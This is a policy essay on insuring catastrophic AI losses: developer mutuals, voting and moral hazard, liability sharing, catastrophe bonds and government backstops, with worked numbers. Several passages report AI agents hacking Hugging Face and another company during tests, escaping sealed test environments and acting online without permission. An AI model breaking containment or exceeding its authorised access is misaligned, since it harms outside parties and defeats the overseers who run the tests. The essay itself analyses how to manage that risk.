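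Calls cost members less than contributing capital up front, but they are less dependable. An AI accident large enough to trigger them might also frighten customers and investors away from every other developer, so members would owe money when it was hardest to raise. The mutual could reduce this risk by asking for collateral, as NEIL does when a member lacks a good credit rating.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that an AI mutual would also work with commercial insurers and reinsurers, but would not get most of its capacity from them. The report sketches a "coverage tower" made of layers, each of which pays only after the one below it has run out. Private money would cover the first losses, and the government would cover losses above that. The proportions it gives for these layers are illustrative.

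Members would also have to agree on voting rules. If a mutual had five members with one vote each and a simple majority could pass a safety rule, three members could pass rules that mainly burden the other two. For example, three developers that keep their models on their own servers could ban the release of model weights, which would not affect their own business but would hurt a rival that gives its models away. Requiring four votes out of five would protect the minority but would also let any two members block a stricter standard. If members that paid higher premiums got more votes, the riskiest members might have the most say.

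Whether members would write lax rules for themselves, as critics often object, depends on who bears the losses. Suppose a rule would cost each of the five members $60 million a year and eliminate everyone's 1% annual chance of a $10 billion accident. Each member would save, on average, $28 million a year on its own accidents and $18 million on each of its four rivals' accidents, or $100 million in all. The savings exceed the cost, so every member would vote for the rule without outside pressure.

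Now suppose a stricter rule would cost each member $150 million a year and prevent accidents that do $25 billion of harm, of which the developers would have to pay only $10 billion, perhaps because many victims could not prove what had hurt them. The rule would save the public $250 million a year per member, but it would save each member only $100 million, so all five would vote against it, even without conspiring or acting in bad faith. A mutual would probably enforce rules against harm its members pay for and neglect other harm unless outsiders have a say in its standards.

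The members might also try to limit the harms they are liable for. Trout responds to the worry that insurers would lobby against wider liability by arguing that lawyers for injured people balance insurers' lawyers within bar associations, that some courts award higher damages when a defendant is insured, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. These answers fit a commercial insurer better than an AI mutual, whose owners would be the potential defendants themselves and include some of the richest companies in the world.

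### What competitors would have to show one another

Peer review would require rivals to reveal how their systems failed. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the two companies were negotiating a more limited exchange in September 2026. A legally binding agreement would let each company test the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and neither could keep the data it collected.

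This suggests close competitors are willing to test one another's models to some extent. But the proposed deal covers models each company already sells to the public. A mutual that insured against accidents during development would also need access to unreleased models, test environments and internal incident reports.

Trout suggests that developers could occasionally lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do with INPO. But an engineer from Google might spend a year learning about OpenAI's weaknesses and then go back to Google.

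The mutual could limit the damage by having its permanent staff handle the most sensitive material. After an incident at OpenAI, for example, the staff could tell other members which kind of safeguard had failed and how to check their own, without describing how OpenAI trained the model. Engineers borrowed from members could work on general standards, or wait some months before returning to similar work at their own companies. But if members see less for themselves, they have to trust the staff more, and the mutual can make less use of their expertise.

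### The Hugging Face attack under a mutual

The July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during a test, shows how such a scheme might work. Li (2026) writes in the Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push Ahead with AI Safety Organisation* that the attack made developers' work on common standards more urgent.

The mutual in the example would probably have paid nothing. Even if Hugging Face had claimed $50 million for investigating the attack and repairing its systems, the whole amount would have fallen within OpenAI's $1 billion retention. The policy covers only harm to others, so it would not have covered any money OpenAI lost by interrupting its own work.

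A much larger attack like this could have led to a dispute over the policy's wording. Liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured causes on purpose, and here the agents broke in without their developer telling them to. The contract would need to state that unauthorised acts by a member's own AI systems count as accidents. It would also need to cover models in testing, because a policy that began when a product went on sale would not have covered this attack.

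Peer review would have mattered more than the insurance payment. The outside investigators had six days on site. A mutual could have required OpenAI to report the attack within a few days, preserve its logs, and admit a standing team for as long as the investigation took. The duty to report would have to apply to incidents of any size, since most would cost less than the $1 billion retention and never lead to a claim.

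The other members would have had a financial reason to take the findings seriously. Suppose the review convinced them that OpenAI's chance of causing a $10 billion accident was 2% a year instead of 1%. The mutual's expected payments for OpenAI would rise by $90 million a year, and the other four members would bear $72 million of that. They could demand better containment by a fixed date and impose a surcharge on OpenAI until it complied.

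They might also have found the same weakness in their own systems. Anthropic's models have escaped supposedly sealed tests too, so at least two likely members had containment problems. A warning after either company's first escape would have given the other something specific to check.

It is less clear whether a mutual would have prevented the attack. If some of the 80 incidents that California's attorney general alleges came before July, and OpenAI had reported them, the mutual might have intervened in time. But the mutual would have depended on OpenAI to recognise and report incidents that had not yet done serious harm. Inspectors could also have approved the test environment and missed the way out that the agents found.

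### Why a rich developer would join

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about starting an AI insurance company, *investigating an insurance for ai startup*, dismisses frontier developers as customers because most of them are too large to need outside insurance and they understand the risk much better than an insurer would. A mutual reduces the information problem, because some of its owners understand the technology as well as the member they are insuring, but it doesn't address the objection about size.

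If Google joined the five-member mutual, it would take on a share of the losses of smaller and perhaps riskier companies in return for protection it doesn't need. It might join anyway to share the cost of safety research, to reduce the chance that a competitor's accident discredits the whole industry, or to persuade Congress that regulation is unnecessary. But Google could get most of these benefits if the other four formed the mutual without it.

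Trout's answer is a legal mandate, but he explains that a poorly designed one would create a lot of insurance without much effect on the worst risks. A law might, for example, require many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Several commercial insurers would probably compete for the business, and they would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use their pure captives, which would do little to make them safer.

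He would instead require a few developers to buy much more cover for a short list of catastrophes, and would bar pure captives. People in the industry told him that some insurers might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The same amount of ordinary cyber cover typically costs between $150,000 and $1.5 million. He expects commercial insurers would not offer the cover if the law required much more than $500 million.

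Under the mandate, developers could form a mutual, which would keep premiums down by returning any surplus to them. If they failed to agree, the government could make commercial insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take on alone. Trout expects this pool to cost developers much more than a mutual and to put less effort into prevention, so he treats it as a threat that would push them towards a mutual, though he still considers it an excellent second best.

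Barring pure captives also matters for smaller developers. If Google and Microsoft could satisfy the law by insuring themselves, the remaining companies would have to form a pool without the two members best able to pay. Trout warns that this could leave the rest of the industry without affordable cover and weaken competition. The government would also have to ensure that an insurer existed before the mandate took effect. Otherwise developers would have no policy to buy and the law would stop AI development, an outcome Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory".

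The proposed minimum of $2 billion is too small to change the largest developers' incentives by itself, since Trout estimates that Alphabet or Microsoft could pay ten times as much. His mandate's benefits would have to come mainly from inspections, shared research and the conditions a compulsory insurer could attach to its policies.

A mandate also makes expulsion more serious. A developer that leaves a voluntary mutual loses its cover and carries on without inspections. Under a mandate, losing cover could force it to stop work, so the mutual's members would have the power to close down a competitor. They might be too reluctant or too eager to use this power, so a public authority would probably need to review their decision. Competition law would also limit the power.

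Smaller penalties would be easier to use, such as a higher retention, a surcharge, or the loss of voting rights until the member repairs a fault. The contract would also have to keep each member liable for accidents that happened while it belonged. Otherwise, a member could resign on Tuesday to escape a $1.8 billion call for a rival's accident on Monday, and the promise to share losses would be worthless.

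### Developers who would stay outside

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the most likely members of a mutual, are already planning a safety body without insurance, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers.

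Li reports that SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. Dattani and his co-authors want a mutual to do some of the same work. However, nothing in Li's account would make Google pay for an accident at OpenAI, so SAFA's members would have less reason than a mutual's to enforce the standards on each other. A mutual could support SAFA by making compliance with its standards a condition of coverage, much as NEIL uses its policies to keep plant owners in INPO.

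SAFA's prospective membership suggests who might refuse to join a mutual. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to face SAFA's first round of evaluations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that coordinates risk management, according to a Lawfare article.

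If Meta and xAI stayed out, the mutual would have three members instead of five. A $10 billion accident would then cost the firm at fault $4 billion and each of the other two $3 billion. The members would have more reason to watch each other, but a single accident could strain the finances of OpenAI or Anthropic.

A mutual may lose careful developers and fail to attract careless ones. Suppose four members each have a 0.5% chance a year of a $10 billion accident and the fifth has a 3% chance. The mutual should expect to pay $450 million a year from the shared $9 billion layer. If all five contribute equally, each pays $90 million, which is twice the expected cost of a careful member's own risk and gives the careful members a reason to leave. If contributions follow risk, the fifth member owes $270 million a year and must accept demands for expensive repairs. Its managers may also believe that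 their models are safer than the mutual thinks.

Compulsory membership would address both problems but has poor political prospects. Li reports that the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. A mutual would face the same suspicion if its largest members set entry requirements that only they could afford.

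Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder for a mutual to deal with. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, the mutual can make the developer fix a fault or switch the model off. Once thousands of people have copies, nobody can recall them all, and users can remove the safeguards. It may also be unclear whether a court would hold the developer or the user responsible for any harm. A mutual could refuse to cover such releases or charge a large premium beforehand, but this would affect only developers that wanted its cover.

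A foreign developer could also ignore an American mandate unless the law applied to everyone who sold AI services in the United States. Shipping is a partial precedent, since many countries require ship operators to carry P&I cover. But a Chinese company that gave its model weights away would have no American sales to lose. The mutual's members would then be paying for safety rules that some of their competitors avoided, and they would cite this to argue for weaker rules.

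### Making rivals pay by law

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a law that would apply whether or not developers formed a mutual. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He borrows the idea from American state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that has failed.

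Friedman thinks the cleanest way to limit moral hazard is probably for rivals to pay nothing until the developer at fault has exhausted its own money. In the five-member example, rivals instead start paying after the first $1 billion. The table compares the mutual with this version of residual liability for a developer with $12 billion. It assumes that all four rivals count as equally risky, that each can pay its share, and that the mutual stops paying when a loss passes $10 billion.

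| Accident and scheme | Developer at fault pays | Each rival pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, no scheme | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion, mutual | $2.8 billion | $1.8 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion, residual liability | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $30 billion, no scheme | $12 billion | Nothing | $18 billion |
| $30 billion, mutual | $12 billion | $1.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
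| $30 billion, residual liability | $12 billion | $4.5 billion | Nothing |

This version of residual liability preserves the developer's own incentive to prevent accidents and pays victims in full after the larger accident. But it gives rivals no financial reason to worry about accidents that the developer can pay for itself. They would care most about the financially weakest companies and very little about Alphabet, even if it were careless.

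Friedman accepts that waiting until a developer runs out of money may not be the best rule for AI, because bankrupting it could itself do harm. The company might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or a less careful competitor might buy its assets. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay, or a decision by a public authority. If rivals had to pay sooner, the developer could repay their money over time as a loan, and the government could cut off the developer's grants. He also argues that any remaining moral hazard has a benefit, because developers who expect a rival to become reckless when they are the ones paying have more reason to restrain it.

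Making developers liable for a rival's disasters works only if they can restrain that rival. Friedman expects developers to make safety agreements or form mutuals voluntarily, perhaps with tiers of cover that depend on how many safety practices a member has adopted. His law could give even Google a reason to join, because Google would already be liable for its rivals' disasters. A mutual of the same five companies would not reduce what they owed as a group, but it would let them save in advance and inspect one another.

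The method for dividing the bill would need more work. Friedman proposes shares that reflect each developer's riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These inputs are hard to hide, but they measure a developer's size better than its care. Two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one spent ten times as much on safety. Friedman also points out that his scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for a catastrophe, the other developers will rarely have to pay.

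### Pools for AI vendors and their customers

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes mutuals for the companies that sell and use AI agents, modelled on the P&I clubs, with separate pools for finance, health care and human resources. Membership would be compulsory above a certain scale, for example for employers that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Elected boards of vendors and users would set the safety requirements and could suspend the cover of members that did not meet them.

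The pools would pay victims without making them prove fault. If a hiring system wrongly rejected a group of applicants, the applicants could claim from the human resources pool, perhaps under a fixed scale of compensation. The pool could then recover the money from any member at fault, such as a vendor that had concealed a known flaw or an employer that had ignored a rule about human oversight. This would be quicker for victims than suing several companies that blame each other.

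Each pool might pay the first $50 million of a claim, and the pools together would share anything between $50 million and $500 million. Reinsurers would cover the rest. With many more members than a mutual of frontier developers, such pools could spread ordinary losses much better. But a $40 million claim shared equally among 1,000 members would cost each of them only $40,000, which is hardly enough to make one hospital investigate another's software. Sharing a loss also reduces what the member at fault pays, as the five-member example shows. Afroze is therefore wrong to infer that the P&I clubs are free of moral hazard because everyone pays for a large loss.

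Sharing large claims across sectors would help only if the sectors had them at different times. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of AI deployments. A fault in one of these models could produce claims in all three pools at once.

The pools would also miss accidents that happen before anyone uses a product, because Afroze would bring in vendors based on how many decisions or applications their systems process. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved no loan or job applications. Covering that kind of accident would require a scheme that insures the developers themselves.

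## Why catastrophic AI losses are hard to insure

A mutual of frontier developers would have to cover losses that most commercial insurers avoid. Insurers have long used a set of tests to decide whether a risk is insurable, and catastrophic AI losses do badly on nearly all of them.

### Five tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether a risk can be insured, which insurers still use. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to ordinary business use of generative AI. According to CSIS, it found that generative AI failed three criteria, struggled with five and passed one. Two of the failed criteria concerned the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customer. In one passage CSIS gives the third as the average size of a loss, and in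 another as the frequency of losses. For catastrophes at frontier developers, five tests matter most.

To be insurable, losses should be largely independent, so that one policyholder's bad luck is offset by another's good luck. But frontier developers train their models in similar ways and face the same attackers, and one court ruling could make all of them liable for the same kind of harm. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a test, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. That month the UK AI Security Institute also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 safety tests. CSIS notes that none of these incidents did substantial harm, but similar failures at three developers within weeks suggest a common cause.

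For a risk to be insurable, the largest possible loss should have a limit. An insurer can cap its policy, but then someone else has to bear the rest. The largest AI loss that CSIS lists is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and a catastrophe could cost hundreds of times as much. In one model of terrorism with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, the worst case is a $625 billion loss, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The law does not always allow a cap. American workers' compensation insurers, which cover employees hurt at work, cannot exclude terrorism or limit their total payments, and the broker Aon told the Treasury that without federal support their only way to reduce the risk would be to leave the business.

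An insurer should be able to estimate how likely a loss is. Suppose the five members of a mutual go ten years without a catastrophe. Those 50 developer-years are consistent with an annual risk anywhere from zero to about 6%, because even at 6% there is roughly a 5% chance of 50 developer-years without a catastrophe. The expected cost of a $9 billion policy could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $540 million a year. The members would have learned even less than this range suggests, because the models of year ten would have little in common with those of year one.

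The richest developers should be able to afford the premium, although it has to cover the cost of capital as well as expected claims. If an insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $9 billion, its expected claims are $90 million a year. If it keeps the full $9 billion in safe assets that earn 4%, but its investors want 10%, it needs another $540 million a year to make up the difference. The premium is then seven times the expected loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the richest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times.

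Finally, insurers need enough capital and must be willing to risk it. A large insurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated policies, because hurricanes, shipwrecks and factory fires rarely all cause large losses in the same year. A mutual that insures only frontier developers has no other business to offset a bad year.

CSIS considers lack of information the most fundamental failure. Fathom, which promotes licensed private auditors as the remedy, sponsored the CSIS research. A mutual has an information advantage because its owners understand the technology. But better information would not make the losses independent of one another or provide the money to pay for them.

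### Why more members do not cure correlation

Insurers usually reduce uncertainty by adding members. Suppose each of n members has an uncertain loss with variance σ², a measure of how widely the loss varies around its average. The correlation between any two members' losses, ρ, is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the members share all losses equally, the variance of the average loss, which is what each member pays, is

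σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

This result comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n², because each member pays one nth of the total. The first term comes from bad luck that affects one member at a time, and it shrinks as the mutual grows. The second term does not contain n, so adding members never reduces it.

| Members | Correlation | Variance of the average loss |
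|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.2σ² |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6σ² |
| 500 | 0 | 0.002σ² |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.501σ² |

If the correlation between members' losses were 0.5, a mutual with 500 members would spread its losses no better than one with two independent members. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a mutual of any size would do no better than one with ten independent members.

In the earlier example of a five-member mutual, each developer has a 1% chance a year of a $10 billion accident, and the mutual pays $9 billion of it. If the correlation between the developers' accidents is 0.5, an accident at one means each of the others has about a 50% chance of an accident in the same year, instead of 1%. The mutual should then expect about three claims in total, or $27 billion. Nobody has measured this correlation for frontier developers, and it may be much lower. At 0.1, the chance for each of the others would still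 be about 11%.

A small mutual would struggle to cover catastrophic losses even if its members' losses were independent. The five-member mutual expects to pay an average of $450 million a year. In about 95 years out of 100 it would pay nothing, and in nearly all the others it would owe $9 billion, or 20 years of expected claims. If that happened in the second year, the mutual would have collected only a tenth of the money in premiums. A mutual with 500 independent members of the same kind would expect five claims a year and could pay a typical year's claims from that year's premiums.

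The mutual's safety rules could make its members' losses more correlated. If all five members adopt the same containment software, each may become less likely to have an accident, but a flaw in the software would expose them all at once. The mutual could let members meet its standards in different ways, but their audits would then be harder to compare. It could also buy reinsurance, since a reinsurer can hold AI risk alongside unrelated risks such as hurricanes and shipwrecks, but it would still depend on what commercial reinsurers are willing to cover.

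### What insurers offer now

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its October 2026 share offering that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to National Law Review, it also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit.

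Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence about the insurance market, which Anthropic knows as a customer.

The policies on sale are consistent with the warning. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, while the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Munich Re each offer up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay at most 3% of the losses from a $10 billion accident. CSIS points out that a single large company can buy billions of dollars of property or marine cargo insurance. So the industry has the capital, but it will not commit that much to AI developers.

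Insurers are removing AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest, which bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could then lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to much of the industry, is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

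An insurer that files for the option to exclude AI may never use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Insurance brokers also oppose the exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step", and it will recommend that clients go elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

Businesses left without cover often cannot recover their losses from the developer either. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. If one faulty model disrupted thousands of companies, a developers' mutual might pay only a small part of the damage. People who never signed a contract with the developer could still sue for their full losses.

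The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber risk. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects coverage limits in the billions to be achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but it treats catastrophes from frontier AI as a separate problem.

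Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, draws a similar distinction in a 2026 study of which AI risks insurers can cover, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He thinks carefully designed policies can cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, along with some liability claims and AI-enabled cyber incidents. Failures that hit many organisations at once, losses with no clear responsible party and extreme scenarios with little history are much harder to insure.

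Eling also examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, in which recorded cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year. He warns against using these figures to estimate losses, because they partly reflect better reporting and wider use of AI. In one database, systems without human oversight had more than twice the rate of physical harm of fully supervised ones. This difference does not by itself justify a premium discount for oversight, because the unsupervised systems may have been used for more dangerous work.

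### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Without a history of claims, an insurer can turn to scenario models, expert judgement and near misses.

A scenario model simulates an event and calculates how much each policy would pay. The U.S. Treasury modelled a self-spreading ransomware attack on an operating system and applied it to about two million cyber policies from 61 insurers. The average modelled loss was $239 million a year, but there was a one-in-100 modelled chance each year of losing at least $3.3 billion and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing at least $49 billion. An insurer that set aside the average loss every year would need about 200 years to save $49 billion.

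The Treasury could compare this scenario with the WannaCry worm of 2017, which infected about 300,000 computers in 150 countries and caused an estimated $4 billion of losses, of which insurers paid $60 million. Modellers have no comparable event for an AI system that escapes human control and does lasting damage.

Trout, who studied how insurers price cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, responds to critics of cyber pricing by noting that insurers made a profit even in the year of the NotPetya attack. But NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion, and the one-in-1,000 loss in the Treasury's model is 16 times larger. Surviving NotPetya does not show that insurers have priced the larger loss correctly. Pandemic insurance is even less encouraging, because the reinsurers behind the shipowners' mutuals still restrict cover for pandemics.

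Expert judgement can fill gaps in a model, but the estimate may depend heavily on how the insurer combines opinions. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of a $10 billion accident at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The expected cost of the mutual's $9 billion layer is $90 million a year if the insurer uses the median (1%) and about $260 million if it uses the mean (nearly 2.9%). Insurance professionals may not know enough to narrow the range. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market about AI in 2025 and found that their answers rested mostly on opinion rather than data.

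Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. An insurer can estimate how often the first step towards a disaster occurs, then multiply by the chance of each later step. Suppose AI agents escape from test environments 20 times a year across the industry, one escape in 100 causes serious harm, and one serious case in 100 becomes a catastrophe. The annual chance of a catastrophe is then 0.2%. Good records would give the insurer an accurate figure for the first number, but it would still have to guess the other two. If both guesses were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true chance could be as low as 0.02% or as high as 1.8%.

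Collecting near misses requires people to report them. American pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and people who report get some protection from penalties. CSIS recommends a similar federal database for AI, with mandatory reporting of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. It argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software vulnerabilities, because an attacker learns little from hearing that a chatbot invented a medical code. This is less true of the incidents that would matter most to a frontier mutual, because a detailed account of how an agent broke out of a sealed environment could help a person or another agent do the same.

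The federal government could also make insurers practise estimating losses from hypothetical catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts often cannot even list the catastrophes whose probabilities they should estimate, partly because they tend to predict the future only from past experience. It suggests a process in which one group invents and refines detailed scenarios and underwriters estimate the losses.

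*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government have insurers estimate their losses from an invented AI catastrophe each year. The US Treasury already does this for terrorism, requiring most commercial insurers to estimate what they would pay after an invented attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The insurers estimated that they would pay about $14.6 billion in total, nearly nine-tenths of it for the cyberattack. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and his co-authors expect the AI scenarios to suggest precautions even if the loss estimates are rough.

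The exercise would help with only part of the pricing problem. Insurers would estimate how much a given attack would cost them, but would not have to estimate how likely it is. A $50 billion loss adds $50 million a year to expected claims if its annual chance is one in 1,000, and $500 million if it is one in 100. The exercise may also do much less to calm exaggerated fears than its advocates hope, because it puts a cost on whatever scenario the government chooses, however unlikely.

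The Treasury has also left liability policies out of the exercise almost every year, because it is difficult to predict who would sue whom after an attack. An AI mutual would sell liability insurance, so its version of the exercise would have to include those policies. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that AI catastrophes could be much larger than the Treasury's scenarios and could trigger one another, but they reply that insuring terrorism also looked hopeless in late 2001.

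### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, propose that investors should cover extreme AI losses through catastrophe bonds. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI bond would work like this:

1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors such as hedge funds and keeps their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which serves the same purpose as an insurance premium.
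3. If a catastrophe that meets the bond's definition occurs, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
4. If no such catastrophe occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

A mutual could issue these bonds for all its members. The bonds would raise the money before an accident, whereas a call on members for extra contributions afterwards fails if they cannot pay.

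The hardest part is defining the trigger, the event that releases the money. A court award is accurate, but victims may wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows faster payment, but the event might cause no harm, or a disaster might happen without it. Insurance could also pay out when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. This avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which a measurable failure sets the money aside and a court later decides whether to release it.

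Reti and Weil assume that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, that $50 million could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but at the starting size, the bonds would pay at most 5% of the cost of a $10 billion accident. The developers would also pay five to seven times what they could expect to get back, for cover that the richest of them could easily fund themselves. Reti and Weil note that regulators could make the bonds compulsory.

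Each developer's coupon would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer companies would pay less. Investors' willingness to buy the bonds would also indicate how dangerous they think AI is, but the coupon would be hard to interpret. Under Reti and Weil's formula, a 14% coupon could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want a large reward for the uncertainty, or that they expect to lose 3.5% and want a smaller one. Differences between developers' coupons would be easier to interpret, but if the index sets those differences, they would be only as reliable as the audits used to calculate it.

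Investors may also dislike the timing of any loss. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, which is one reason people buy hurricane bonds. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply, so investors would lose money on their bonds and shares at once. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This would reduce their risk, but they would probably pass the cost on to developers.

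### Terrorism insurance as a model for a government backstop

Governments have stepped in before when insurers would not cover a risk. The Price-Anderson Act did so for nuclear power, and in 1993 Britain backed a mutual reinsurance pool after Irish Republican Army bombings drove reinsurers out of the market for terrorism cover. In the United States, ordinary commercial policies generally covered terrorism until the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude it, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The Treasury sets out how the programme works:

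1. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who can turn it down.
2. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, each insurer pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance that the programme covers.
3. Once insured losses across the industry pass $200 million, the Treasury pays 80% of each insurer's losses above that 20%.
4. Insurers and the Treasury together pay no more than $100 billion a year.
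5. The Treasury can recover its money later through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. When insurers' own payments fall below a threshold, which is $58.7 billion in 2026, it must collect 140% of the amounts that the law requires it to recover.

For example, an insurer with $1 billion of premiums might face $700 million of claims after an attack. It would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

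About three-quarters of eligible policies now include some terrorism cover, not counting workers' compensation, where it is compulsory. Insurers other than captives earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* quotes the sponsor of a bill to extend the backstop programme, who says the programme has never had a claim. It has shown that a backstop can keep insurers in a market, but nobody has tested whether it would pay quickly and fairly.

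The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend the programme through 2034. The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway (2026), *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). At that point the two chambers still had to settle differences over some of the thresholds (Rosanes (2026), *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

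The programme would not cover most AI accidents. It applies only when someone causes damage to coerce the public or the government. A terrorist attack using AI could qualify, but an AI agent that broke out of a test and shut down a power grid would not. FDD (2026), an American think tank, makes a similar objection about cyberattacks and recommends a separate federal reinsurer for them.

A backstop for AI would need its own definition of a catastrophe, agreed before one happens. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's highest court heard the case. CSIS wants any AI law to specify which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them.

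### How a free backstop weakens care

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $30 billion accident. The developer and its mutual pay the first $10 billion. A safeguard costing $80 million a year would halve the chance of an accident and so prevent $150 million of expected harm a year. Only $50 million of this falls within the first $10 billion. Whether the mutual would gain by requiring the safeguard depends on who pays the other $20 billion.

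| Who pays the other $20 billion | Yearly saving to the developers | Do they gain from the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| The developers, who can afford it | $150 million | Yes |
| Nobody, because the developers have run out of money | $50 million | No |
| The government, free of charge | $50 million | No |
| The government, for a fixed premium | $50 million | No |
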